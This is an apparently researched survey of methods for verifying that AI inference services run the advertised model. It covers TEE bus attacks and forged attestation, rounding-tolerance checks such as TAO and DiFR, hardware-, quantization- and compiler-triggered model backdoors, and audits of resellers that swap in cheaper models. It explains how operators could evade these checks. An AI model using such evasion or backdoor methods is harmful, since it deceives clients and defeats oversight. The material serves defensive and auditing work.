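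TEE.fail extended bus attacks to DDR5, the newer type of memory, using second-hand equipment that costs under $1,000. Chuang and colleagues tested it on fifth-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel, which a server's owner already has.

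On the Intel machines, the researchers extracted the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys, which let them sign any SGX or TDX report. On the AMD machines, they took signing keys from an encryption program running inside a confidential virtual machine, but they did not obtain AMD's attestation key.

With the stolen Intel key, the attackers also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running workloads with no TEE protection. They presented a genuine signed report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. Normally the confidential virtual machine checks the GPU assigned to it, but an attacker can use a forged Intel report to make it appear that the approved software is doing this check when that software isn't running. One program they attacked this way was a language model interface built with a Phala software kit.

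### Newer attacks that need no hardware

In 2026, researchers broke AMD's SEV-SNP protection without opening the server, the kind of attack it is supposed to stop. Their attack, Fabricked, let the host read and write a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. According to Tom's Hardware, it worked every time. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reports that AMD has since issued updates.

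Updates are less help against Shen and Qin's own attack, BadFuse. AMD derives each chip's attestation key from a secret seed fixed in the hardware and from the firmware's version number. In simplified form, with versions numbered up to 255 and a one-way hash function H,

s₂₅₅ = root seed, and sᵥ₋₁ = H(sᵥ).

Firmware version 12 can hash its secret twice to get the secret for version 10, but version 10 cannot reverse the hash to get version 12's secret. An attacker who breaks old firmware therefore shouldn't be able to sign reports as if the machine ran newer, repaired firmware. But BadFuse extracts the root seed, which gives the attacker the secrets for every version.

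The BadFuse attack requires full control of the host's software and the ability to replace its firmware, which an administrator can often do remotely. Shen and Qin demonstrated it on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, and did not show that it works on later ones. AMD replied that an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack depends on a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. This reply is weak because the earlier flaw is in code that nobody can change after manufacture, and clients relied on the reported firmware version to rule out machines where an attacker could exploit it.

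| Attack | Processors affected | Equipment | What the attacker obtained | GPU attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Third-generation Xeon with SGX, DDR4 | Up to about $1,000 | Intel attestation key | Not demonstrated |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to sealed memory; replay of old contents | Not demonstrated |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 and AMD Zen 5, DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel certification key; a program's signing keys on AMD | Passed with another computer's GPU report |
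| Fabricked (2026) | AMD EPYC with SEV-SNP | None | Access to sealed memory; forged reports | Not demonstrated |
| BadFuse (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | None | Root seed; forged reports for any firmware version | Not demonstrated |

### Why a stolen key is worse than a broken machine

If an operator breaks into one sealed machine, only that machine's clients are at risk, but an operator with a stolen attestation key can sign reports about computers that have no TEE. The operator could advertise a model with 70 billion weights, run one with 8 billion on ordinary GPUs, and send every client a report naming the approved software and the larger model. The signature would still trace back to the chip maker, and the measurements would match.

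Sakurai explains that the chip maker's certificate ties the key used to forge the reports to a permanent identifier of the chip it came from. Somebody who saw the reports sent to many clients might therefore notice that one processor seemed to be doing the work of fifty, but a single client would see nothing unusual.

The equipment is cheap enough that an operator could buy it just to save money. In the last section's example, the operator saved 0.1 cents per request, so $1,000 of equipment would pay for itself after a million requests.

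### The chip makers' replies

Intel and AMD both say that bus attacks are outside the scope of their protection. Intel cites its 2021 paper and does not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It maintains that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail. AMD takes the same position on attacks like Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

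Intel recommends an integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as extra protection against the kind of redirection used in Battering RAM. Intel does not claim that this mode helps against passive reading of the bus. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update, so they expect bus attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

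AMD has been more flexible about another physical attack, which could let an attacker run code on the chip's security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) calls the attack out of scope but lists firmware fixes for several generations of EPYC processors.

The scope statements are consistent with what both companies had published before the attacks. They also largely settle the dispute over current chips, because the manufacturers do not claim that their TEEs are secure against an owner with an interposer.

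### Partial shielding fails even with a perfect chip

Some systems run part of a language model in a TEE and the rest on an ordinary GPU, and add random noise to the data to hide it from the GPU, as Slalom does. The noise has to be fresh each time, and multiplying it by the model's weights inside the TEE is slow. For LLaMA-3 8B, Saini and colleagues found that this step took more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over two seconds per token.

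To save time, several designs prepare K secret vectors and their products in advance, then mix them with random multipliers to make each new mask:

m = α₁n₁ + α₂n₂ + … + α_K n_K.

These masks are much less random than they look. Suppose K = 1 and the secret vector is (1, 2). Every mask then has the form (α, 2α), so the GPU receives the input (x₁, x₂) as (x₁ + α, x₂ + 2α). An attacker can double the first number and subtract the second to get 2x₁ − x₂, which reveals something about the input whatever α was. In a real design, K might be 10 and each vector might have 14,336 entries. The attacker needs only slightly more than ten masks to learn which directions the noise can take, and removing those ten directions leaves nearly all the hidden information intact.

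Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one LLaMA-3 8B layer this way in about six minutes, and repeating the attack on every layer exposes the model's weights. The attack on integrity matters more for predictions. Soter and TSQP check the GPU's results by hiding test inputs with known answers among the real ones. Every test input is a mixture of the same ten stored vectors, so an operator can recognise the tests, answer them correctly and falsify the results for the real inputs.

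The attacks were run on simulations of the protocols instead of the original systems, but this hardly weakens the result, because the flaw is in the protocols' algebra. Mixing a random subset of the vectors each time does not help, since the masks are still combinations of the same few vectors. Using many more vectors isn't practical, because a TEE with 128 megabytes has room for at most about 56 per layer for this model.

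Designs that use fresh noise for every operation avoid the flaw, but they are 37 to 55 times slower. With a 128-token prompt, the first token took 187 seconds instead of 3.61. The TEE could prepare single-use noise in advance, but for the one matrix per layer that Saini and colleagues analysed, the noise and its products would take up about 2.4 megabytes per token, or 2.4 gigabytes for a 1,000-token answer. Running the whole model in a confidential virtual machine and a confidential GPU removes the need for masks, but the client then relies on the hardware that the bus attacks target.

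### Proof of location and other remedies

Ordinary attestation identifies the chip but not who has it. Sakurai proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for the permanent identifier of each processor it guards. The client then checks that the identifier in the attestation report matches one of these certificates. An operator who steals a key from their own machine fails this check, because the organisation never certified that machine's chip. The check adds about 5 milliseconds.

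As alternatives, AMD offers cloud companies special signing keys, and Intel lets owners certify their own SGX and TDX machines. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) also links a confidential virtual machine to a known data centre through a separate security chip, which Sakurai says adds 300 to 550 milliseconds. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of machines and their locations, and requires a majority vote for each addition. For consumer GPUs without a TEE, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes identifying the card by its timing behaviour and adding evidence of its location.

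Proof of location works well when the operator is a reseller who rents machines from a large cloud company and cannot enter the building, but it does little when the operator owns the building. Sakurai does not cover attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines, or tampering before delivery, so the client still has to trust the organisation's guards, staff and suppliers. BadFuse shows that a dishonest administrator could also extract a Milan processor's seed remotely while the processor's identifier remained on the approved list.

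Revoking a stolen key helps only after somebody notices the theft. An organisation that runs its own list can remove a machine faster than the chip maker can, but an anonymous operator can buy another server and start again.

A client could also require matching answers from an Intel machine and an AMD machine. This would help against a software flaw in one company's chips, such as Fabricked. It would help much less against an operator who owns both machines, because the TEE.fail attack broke protections on both companies' chips with cheap equipment.

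The most direct remedy is memory encryption with freshness, in which the ciphertext changes at every write even if the data does not. Combined with integrity checks that reject old contents, it would stop an attacker from matching repeated ciphertexts or replaying old memory. Intel's older SGX design for personal computers protected at most 512 megabytes this way. Server TEEs dropped the protection so that they could cover as much as a terabyte. A binary integrity tree over 64-byte blocks would need 34 levels for a terabyte, compared with 23 for 512 megabytes, and the chip would have to update it at every write. Sakurai considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026.

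### Which operators a TEE is good enough for

A TEE is a reasonable choice for a client who trusts the company that guards the machine but not everyone with access to the machine's software, for example a hospital that rents a confidential GPU from a large cloud company. The hospital should ask for proof of who holds the machine, insist on current firmware, and avoid Milan processors. A hospital that runs a supplier's model on its own server can also use a TEE to protect its predictions from intruders on the network, but the supplier cannot count on it to keep the weights secret from the hospital's staff, who can open the case.

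A TEE alone does not give enough protection against an anonymous provider who keeps the server at home, or against any operator who would gain far more than $1,000 from false answers. These are the operators that decentralised networks most need the chip to control.

The best evidence against this view would be a server processor that encrypts all its memory, detects altered or replayed data, and keeps its attestation key secret after independent teams with physical access have spent months trying to extract it. Evidence that maintenance staff could take a key from a working cloud server unnoticed would also weaken the case for guarded data centres. Clients can already test anonymous providers by re-running a sample of attested answers on the model named in the attestation report. If the results differ by more than rounding can explain, the attestation did not guarantee the prediction.

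## Can rounding differences be told apart from tampering?

A check that re-runs a model has to allow for rounding, because two honest runs rarely produce exactly the same numbers. If the allowed difference is too small, honest operators fail the check, and if it is too large, a dishonest operator can change an answer and still pass. An attacker can also exploit rounding by building a model whose answer depends on which GPU runs it.

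### Why two honest runs differ

A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101.

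How a GPU divides long sums among its processors depends on the batch size, the number of requests it handles together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives an example with two processors and a sum of four numbers. With one request, the GPU splits the sum to keep both processors busy and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each processor adds up whole sums and computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The two orders can round differently, so the last digits of a client's result can depend on what other customers send at the same time.

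The type of GPU also affects rounding, because the software picks a different kernel (the small program that carries out one operation) for each type. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 100-by-100 matrix in which every entry is 0.01. Its squared norm, the sum of the squares of all 10,000 entries, should be exactly 1, but an A100 computes 0.99999994 and an H100 computes 0.99999905. The largest 32-bit number below 1 is 0.99999994, so the A100 is off by one rounding step and the H100 by 16.

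Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab as attributing unpredictable results mainly to changes in a service's load, which change the batch size. Parallel arithmetic alone does not make results unpredictable. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test that multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU and got identical results every time.

Rounding differences can change the text a language model produces. *DiFR* cites a test in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the highest-scoring token, and produced 80 different texts. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version can all change a model's answers significantly. The effect was strongest in reasoning models, where a small early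 difference can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning.

### How much room a tolerance leaves an attacker

An operator who knows the tolerance could shift every intermediate result by the maximum allowed, always towards the same wrong answer. These small shifts could add up, like the pixel changes in an adversarial example. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking system designed to resist this attack and tests how well it does so.

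TAO sets a separate limit for each operation in the model, such as one matrix multiplication. One type of limit comes from calculating how large the rounding error could be. In 32-bit arithmetic, each addition or multiplication changes the exact result by at most a fraction u = 2^−24. For a sum of n numbers, the total error is therefore at most about

(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|).

This worst case assumes that every error has the same sign. If the errors are independent and average zero, they mostly cancel, and the factor (n − 1) shrinks to about 4√(n − 1) with more than 99.9% confidence. For a sum of 4,096 numbers, the limit is then 16 times smaller.

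TAO also uses measured limits. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of GPU and compared the results of every operation between each pair of GPUs. They recorded the percentiles of the differences, kept the largest value found at each percentile, and multiplied it by three as a safety margin. An attacker can't change every number by the largest difference seen, because half of the differences must also stay below the limit for the median. For the two language models they tested, the measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the calculated ones.

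If a challenger re-runs the model and finds a difference above the measured limits, the two sides narrow the dispute down to one operation by the halving method described earlier, except that each round can split the computation into more than two slices. The challenger picks the first slice whose output differs by more than the limits allow. A dispute over BERT-large, a text classifier, took about 11 rounds with two slices per round and about three with 12 or more. Over the whole dispute, the challenger does between 0.4 and 1.2 times the computation of one ordinary run.

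At the final operation, both sides agree on the inputs. If the operator's result is outside the calculated limit, the operator loses. If it is within that limit, a committee of other machines repeats the operation and votes on whether the result is also within the tighter measured limits. The calculated limit does not depend on anyone's honesty, but the vote requires an honest majority.

To test these limits, Yao and colleagues gave them to an attacker, along with the weights and the input. The attacker used projected gradient descent to change the result of every operation at once, trying to raise a chosen wrong answer above the original. Yao and colleagues chose the wrong answers by sorting them into five groups, based on how far each was behind the original, and drawing one at random from each group. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, with a range where the groups differed.

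| Limit on each operation | ResNet-152 (images) | BERT-large (text classes) | Qwen3-8B (next token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated, worst case | 0% | 14.6–58.6% | 6.4–12.6% |
| Calculated, errors assumed independent | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Measured, even when loosened threefold | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The measured limits also caused no disputes in 1,000 honest runs. They are much better than the worst-case limits, but the zeros in the last row make language models look better protected than they are. These models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so a token drawn at random, even from the closest fifth, is nearly always implausible. The published averages imply that the closest group of targets for Qwen3-8B started about 18 logits behind the winning token. The attacks closed this gap by about 0.8 logits within the measured limits, and by about 2 when the limits were three times looser.

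A gap of 0.8 logits means that the leading token is only about 2.2 times as likely as its rival. Gaps this small are common when a model is choosing between two reasonable words, so an operator could probably change some of these choices without exceeding the limits, and one changed token can alter the rest of the answer. The attacks had much less effect on BERT-large, narrowing its gap by only about 0.02 logits within the measured limits.

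Yao and colleagues suggest that everyone agree in advance on a rule for close choices. For example, the rule could use a number derived from public data to choose between the leading tokens, so that the operator has no say. This would help, but the rule needs a cut-off for what counts as close, and rounding can push the gap between tokens across that cut-off too.

Their tests also used 32-bit arithmetic, while most language models run in 16 bits. In bfloat16, the rounding fraction u is 2^−8, 65,536 times as large as in 32-bit arithmetic, so the limits would probably have to be much looser. New GPUs and software versions also need fresh measurements, or honest operators could end up in disputes.

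### Comparing tokens chosen with the same random numbers

Random token choice also leaves a dishonest operator some freedom, since TOPLOC does not check how the tokens were chosen. *DiFR*, by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, removes most of this freedom by giving the operator and the checker the same seed, the starting number from which a program generates its random numbers.

Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to each logit and taking the highest total. If ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, gᵢ is its random number and T is the temperature (a setting for how random the choice is), the program picks the token with the largest

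ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ.

Suppose two tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.5, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives the random numbers 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the program picks the second token. A checker that computes logits of 2.01 and 1.49 gets totals of 2.31 and 2.59 and picks the same token. If the operator had returned the first token, its score would be 2.59 − 2.31 = 0.28, the difference between the checker's two totals. DiFR averages these scores over many tokens and caps the largest ones.

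When the operator and checker used the same seed, their tokens matched more than 98% of the time. An operator who uses a small model to generate the answer would have to match the large model's tokens almost every time, which is hard to do without running the large model.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with between 8 and 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each set-up. DiFR separated a model with 4-bit weights from the 16-bit original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a smaller saving, in which the operator keeps the weights at 16 bits but stores the model's working memory of earlier tokens in 8 bits. The researchers also simulated an operator who adjusts the temperature until the text looks as probable as it should. This evaded a simpler test based on probabilities, but not DiFR.

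The results were weaker for Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest runs came from two types of GPU. The standard score then missed a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 and a bug that, for 1% of tokens, chose at random between the top two candidates. DiFR caught both when the checker used the same GPU type and software as the operator. Giving more weight to rare large scores also helped.

Running Qwen3-30B-A3B through Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM changed its output about as much as the 8-bit working memory did, even though nobody had tampered with the Hugging Face version. Karvonen and colleagues left this set-up out of their main honest baseline because including it would have hidden cheating with 8-bit working memory. A test can measure how far a run departs from a reference, but the client and the operator still have to agree on which departures are acceptable.

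A second version of the method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations instead of tokens. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and needed 25–75% less data than earlier methods to reach the same accuracy. It doesn't check how the operator chose the tokens, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both versions where the stakes are high.

DiFR works well against an operator who cheats on every answer to save money, because the small scores add up over thousands of tokens. It protects much less against one who wants to change a single answer. If 2% of tokens can differ through rounding, an honest 1,000-token answer may contain about 20 mismatches. An operator who changes only a few nearly tied token choices would add a few scores close to zero, which look just like rounding.

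### When the GPU decides the answer

Unlike the attacks described so far, a hardware-triggered backdoor does not require a dishonest operator. The attacker supplies the model or alters it before delivery, and the operator runs it exactly as delivered. The victim might test the model on one type of GPU and then deploy it on another, where it gives a different answer to an input the attacker has chosen.

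Suppose a model outputs "safe" when the squared norm from the matrix example is above 0.9999995 and "unsafe" otherwise. The A100's result of 0.99999994 is above this threshold and the H100's 0.99999905 is below it, so the same input produces "safe" on the A100 and "unsafe" on the H100.

Möller and colleagues create this situation in a real network in two steps. They first train the model a little further so that the two highest logits for one chosen picture are nearly equal, while keeping the weights close to their original values. They then make 256 slightly different copies and look for one that gives different answers on the two GPUs. Some copies have five flipped bits. Others have their weights in a different order, which would make no difference in exact arithmetic but changes the order in which the GPU adds numbers. If no copy works, they repeat both steps, up to six times in total.

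They tested three image classifiers (ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and a vision transformer) on five NVIDIA GPU configurations: an H100, an A100, a partitioned A100, an A40 and a Quadro RTX 6000. For each pair of configurations they made 100 attempts, each with a different target picture. They report success rates above 94% on all pairs except the ordinary and partitioned A100 with ResNet-18, which gave identical results down to the last bit. But their 32-bit averages for the vision transformer are as low as 94%, with a spread of six percentage points, so a few other pairs must have fallen below 94% too. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original accuracy.

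The attack can also target one GPU type. In most cases, more than 90% of attempts produced a model that failed on the chosen type and answered correctly on all the others, but the rate was 64% for the vision transformer on the H100. A tester who tries several GPU types could therefore miss the backdoor if the deployed type is not among them.

The practical danger is smaller than these success rates suggest. The attack worked on up to four chosen pictures per model more than half the time, but failed with larger sets. It also kept working only when random changes to the input were small, up to about 1,000 rounding steps. For a pixel value near 1, that is roughly 0.00006, much less than one brightness step in an ordinary picture. A new photograph of the same scene would probably not trigger the backdoor, so the attacker has to get almost the exact target file into the system. Möller and colleagues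 tested only image classifiers that process one picture at a time.

The table shows how often the backdoor still worked after three of the defences they tried.

| Defence | Vision transformer | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed precision (some of the arithmetic in 16 bits) | About 25% | About 10% | About 20% |
| One step of further training on clean data | 6.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
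| Three steps of further training | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0% |

Changing the batch size did not reliably remove the backdoor. Depending on the model and the GPUs, it removed the backdoor, weakened it or left it almost untouched. Möller and colleagues recommend changing the model before deployment, for example by further training, because even a small change to the weights usually breaks the near-tie between the two highest logits that the backdoor needs. The altered weights would not match a fingerprint published earlier, so the model owner has to do this training before publishing the fingerprint. A service could also flag any prediction whose two highest logits differ by less than the rounding error.

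A hardware-triggered backdoor can also make an honest operator look dishonest. If a network re-runs a request on a different type of GPU and compares only the final answers, an operator who ran the model faithfully could lose a deposit. Comparing the logits would show that the two runs differ by no more than rounding.

### Backdoors that appear after testing

Owners often change a model between testing and deployment. They quantize the weights, storing them with fewer bits, and compile the model for a particular chip. Either step can activate a backdoor that is absent from the version they tested.

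Quantization gives an attacker much larger differences to exploit than a change of GPU does. Suppose quantization rounds every weight to the nearest 0.1. Ten weights of 0.149 add up to 1.49 before rounding and 1.0 afterwards, while ten weights of 0.151 go from 1.51 to 2.0. Rounding has widened the gap between the two sums from 0.02 to 1.0. An attacker can therefore choose weights so that the original model behaves well but its logits shift towards a wrong answer once somebody quantizes it. Möller and colleagues cite two papers, from 2021 and 2023, that produced backdoors through quantization alone.

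*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen et al., 2025) shows that an attacker can exploit the ordinary changes a compiler makes to a model, even if the compiler itself is not malicious. The original file's fingerprint reveals neither kind of backdoor, so the owner has to test the compiled and quantized version on the type of chip that will run it, and commit to that version.

Some attackers don't need to alter the model. In earlier work, Möller and colleagues built inputs for which the same model makes different predictions depending on the arithmetic library it uses. Any client who can send a request could try this, but wouldn't control which library the service uses.

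### Certificates that assume exact arithmetic

Rounding can also undermine a mathematical guarantee about a model. Some verification programs try to prove that a model's prediction stays the same for every input within a given distance of a chosen input. If such a program assumes exact arithmetic, its proof may not hold for the deployed model, which rounds at every step.

Suppose the program proves that the correct answer's logit stays at least 0.0000001 above every other logit. If rounding can change that margin by 0.000001, the real network may still give a wrong answer inside the certified region. An attacker would look for an input near the edge of that region, where the proven margin is smallest.

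According to Möller and colleagues, Jia and Rinard exploited such numerical differences to evade verification in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021). Yao and colleagues cite this paper and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, as evidence that networks certified in exact arithmetic can fail in practice. A verifier can avoid the problem by requiring a lead larger than the greatest possible rounding error. This requires either knowing which kernels and number formats the operator will use or allowing for the worst of them. TAO's worst-case limits suggest that allowing for the worst would be so cautious for a large network that many safe predictions would get no certificate.

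### Making every run identical

If honest runs always gave exactly the same result, a checker could reject any difference. Identical results are already possible on a single type of GPU. Batch-invariant kernels add up each request's numbers in the same order however many other requests the GPU is handling, so the same prompt produces the same text every time if the seed for the random choices is fixed.

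The main drawback is slower inference, because a fixed order prevents the GPU from dividing the work in the fastest way for each batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that Thinking Machines' first version slowed inference by 61.5%. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to about 34% in SGLang, but still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

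Larger models can lose more throughput. In tests on three of them, Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode cut throughput by up to 74%. At 74%, an operator would need almost four times as many GPUs to serve the same customers. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request requiring identical results forced the whole batch through the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%, which can slow service for customers who have not asked for identical results.

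*EigenAI* (2026) reports a much smaller delay, about 1.8%, with custom kernels on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs. The developers measured this themselves, and the figure is so far from the other results that it needs independent confirmation. If the result holds for large models under heavy load, there would be much less reason to tolerate rounding differences on matching hardware.

CoRun instead keeps most of the fast kernels. Zhao and colleagues noticed that most of these kernels give a request the same result at any position in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone, then generates tokens in batches of exactly 256, filling any empty places with dummy data. Its throughput was 15–324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. In a test with 32 requests, generating one round of new tokens took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 32.6 with CoRun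 and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels.

When few customers are active, the GPU wastes most of its work on dummy data. With a single request, CoRun became slower than the batch-invariant mode once the batch had more than 64 places, so it suits large offline jobs better than a chat service with few users. Zhao and colleagues argue mathematically that the results are identical, but they tested this on only 32 prompts per model, with answers of at most eight tokens.

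LLM-42 generates text at full speed, periodically checks the tokens using a fixed order of arithmetic, and goes back to correct any that differ. According to Zhao and colleagues, another system, MarginGate, runs this check only when the top candidates for the next token score so closely that rounding could change which one is chosen. These methods add the least computation when only a small share of requests need identical results. But limiting them to the requests that will be audited would be unsafe, because the operator would then know which requests it could cheat on.

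Even these slowdowns are small compared with the slowdown from proving every answer. The larger obstacle for open networks is that the methods do not make different machines produce identical results. CoRun's guarantee holds only when the hardware, software and division of the model among GPUs stay the same. Verde, the dispute system from the section on re-running work, uses special operations that give identical results on different types of GPU, but Yao and colleagues note that this takes considerable engineering and slows the computation. Integer models also avoid the problem, because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order. For the same reason, proofs in finite-field arithmetic have no rounding differences to tolerate.

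Identical runs would not stop a hardware-triggered backdoor. On the type of GPU that the attacker chose, the model would give the same wrong answer every time, and a checker using the same type of GPU would confirm it. Re-running the request on a different type of GPU could expose the backdoor, but the checker would then have to allow for rounding differences again.

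## Which of these failures have been seen in real services?

A client's choice among the four views depends partly on which attacker it expects. Spot checks mainly guard against operators who cut costs, while hardening guards against outsiders who send hostile inputs. Commercial services provide a good deal of evidence about cost-cutting operators. Auditors have repeatedly found endpoints (the addresses clients send requests to) whose answers differ from those of the advertised model, but have seldom been able to find out why.

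### Testing a service by its text alone

Most clients of a commercial service receive only text, so they can't use TOPLOC or DiFR, which need activations or seeds from the operator. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) designed a test for this situation in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

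The test scores the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. Its statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD = (average similarity within the trusted set) + (average similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

Suppose that every answer is one word, and that the trusted copy answers "yes" 80% of the time and the service 60%. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two from the service with probability 0.52. One answer from each matches with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The MMD is therefore

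0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

The MMD would be zero if the service and the trusted copy gave "yes" equally often. In a small sample, chance alone produces some difference, so the auditor also compares many pairs of samples drawn from the trusted copy. If the service's MMD is larger than 95% of the MMDs for those pairs, the auditor concludes that the service differs from the trusted copy.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, its median detection rate for compressed and watermarked models was 77.4%. (A watermark is a slight bias in word choice that lets an operator recognise its own text.) The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected nearly every swap between different models, although the rate was only about 75% for some pairs within Meta's Llama family.

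In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, each serving one of four Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its outputs differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different company's model, was. That sounds like substitution, but Perplexity's answers were also less varied than those of the original, which a lower temperature could explain without any change of model. Together AI passed every test, although it was one of only two companies that disclosed an optimisation likely to change the answers, in its case compression. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper states that he did the work at Stanford and that no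 audited company saw the results before publication.)

### Model makers check their hosts

Companies that publish their weights have a reason to run such checks, because users may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi models, built a public test for hosts of Kimi K2. It focuses on tool calls, in which the model sends a request to an outside program, such as a search engine. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends Moonshot's prompts to a host, records when the model calls a tool and with what instructions, and compares this with the results from Moonshot's own service.

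A copy of the November 2025 results in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists 1,958 tool calls from Moonshot's standard service, 1,984 from its faster one and 1,703 from Fireworks, another host. All of Fireworks' calls had the right format. The gap between Fireworks and Moonshot is much larger than the one between Moonshot's two services, but a client can't tell from the counts alone whether the missing calls would have helped.

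An honest host running exactly the right weights could still do badly on the test if it uses an older chat template, the file that converts a conversation into the format the model expects. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match Moonshot's near-perfect tool calling on vLLM, the serving program. Its main advice is to use copies of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates.

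Moonshot later released a broader verifier alongside Kimi K2.6, with reference scores for mathematics and image questions. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that publishing a model is "only half the battle", because it also has to run correctly elsewhere. These checks help find broken installations, but they are much less useful against a dishonest host, which can recognise the published prompts and send them to a properly configured copy of the model.

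### Unofficial resellers

The most worrying results concern resellers of closed models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to these models through their own accounts, often in countries the model's maker does not serve. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services, and four had closed by the time the paper appeared. The risk of losing a deposit or damaging their reputation is unlikely to deter such operators.

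They then tested 24 endpoints at three of the more popular services. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which sends specially chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Three more differed noticeably from the official model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers. A researcher who used one of these services could have published results and attributed them to the wrong model, and a client with a medical question could have acted on a wrong answer.

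*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and more careful audit of 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. It builds on *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by which obscure facts they get right and wrong. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and that at least two of three cheaper models usually missed, and they asked each question five times.

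Seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price gave significantly different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. The worst reseller answered 41% of the Opus questions correctly, while the official service answered all of them correctly. A low price is probably a warning sign, but chance could produce a gap between the two groups at least this large about 7% of the time, and the sample was not random.

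To find out what the test could miss, Wu and colleagues mixed official answers with answers from cheaper models and repeated the comparison 1,000 times for each mixture. The table shows how often the test detected each one.

| Official model and substitute | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, replaced by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
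| GPT-6 Astra, replaced by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, replaced by GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

These rates are optimistic because Wu and colleagues used the same cheaper models to choose the questions. Even so, a reseller could send a quarter of its Astra traffic to Luna, a cheaper model with similar knowledge, and almost always pass. The audit therefore gives stronger evidence about the resellers it flagged than about those it cleared.

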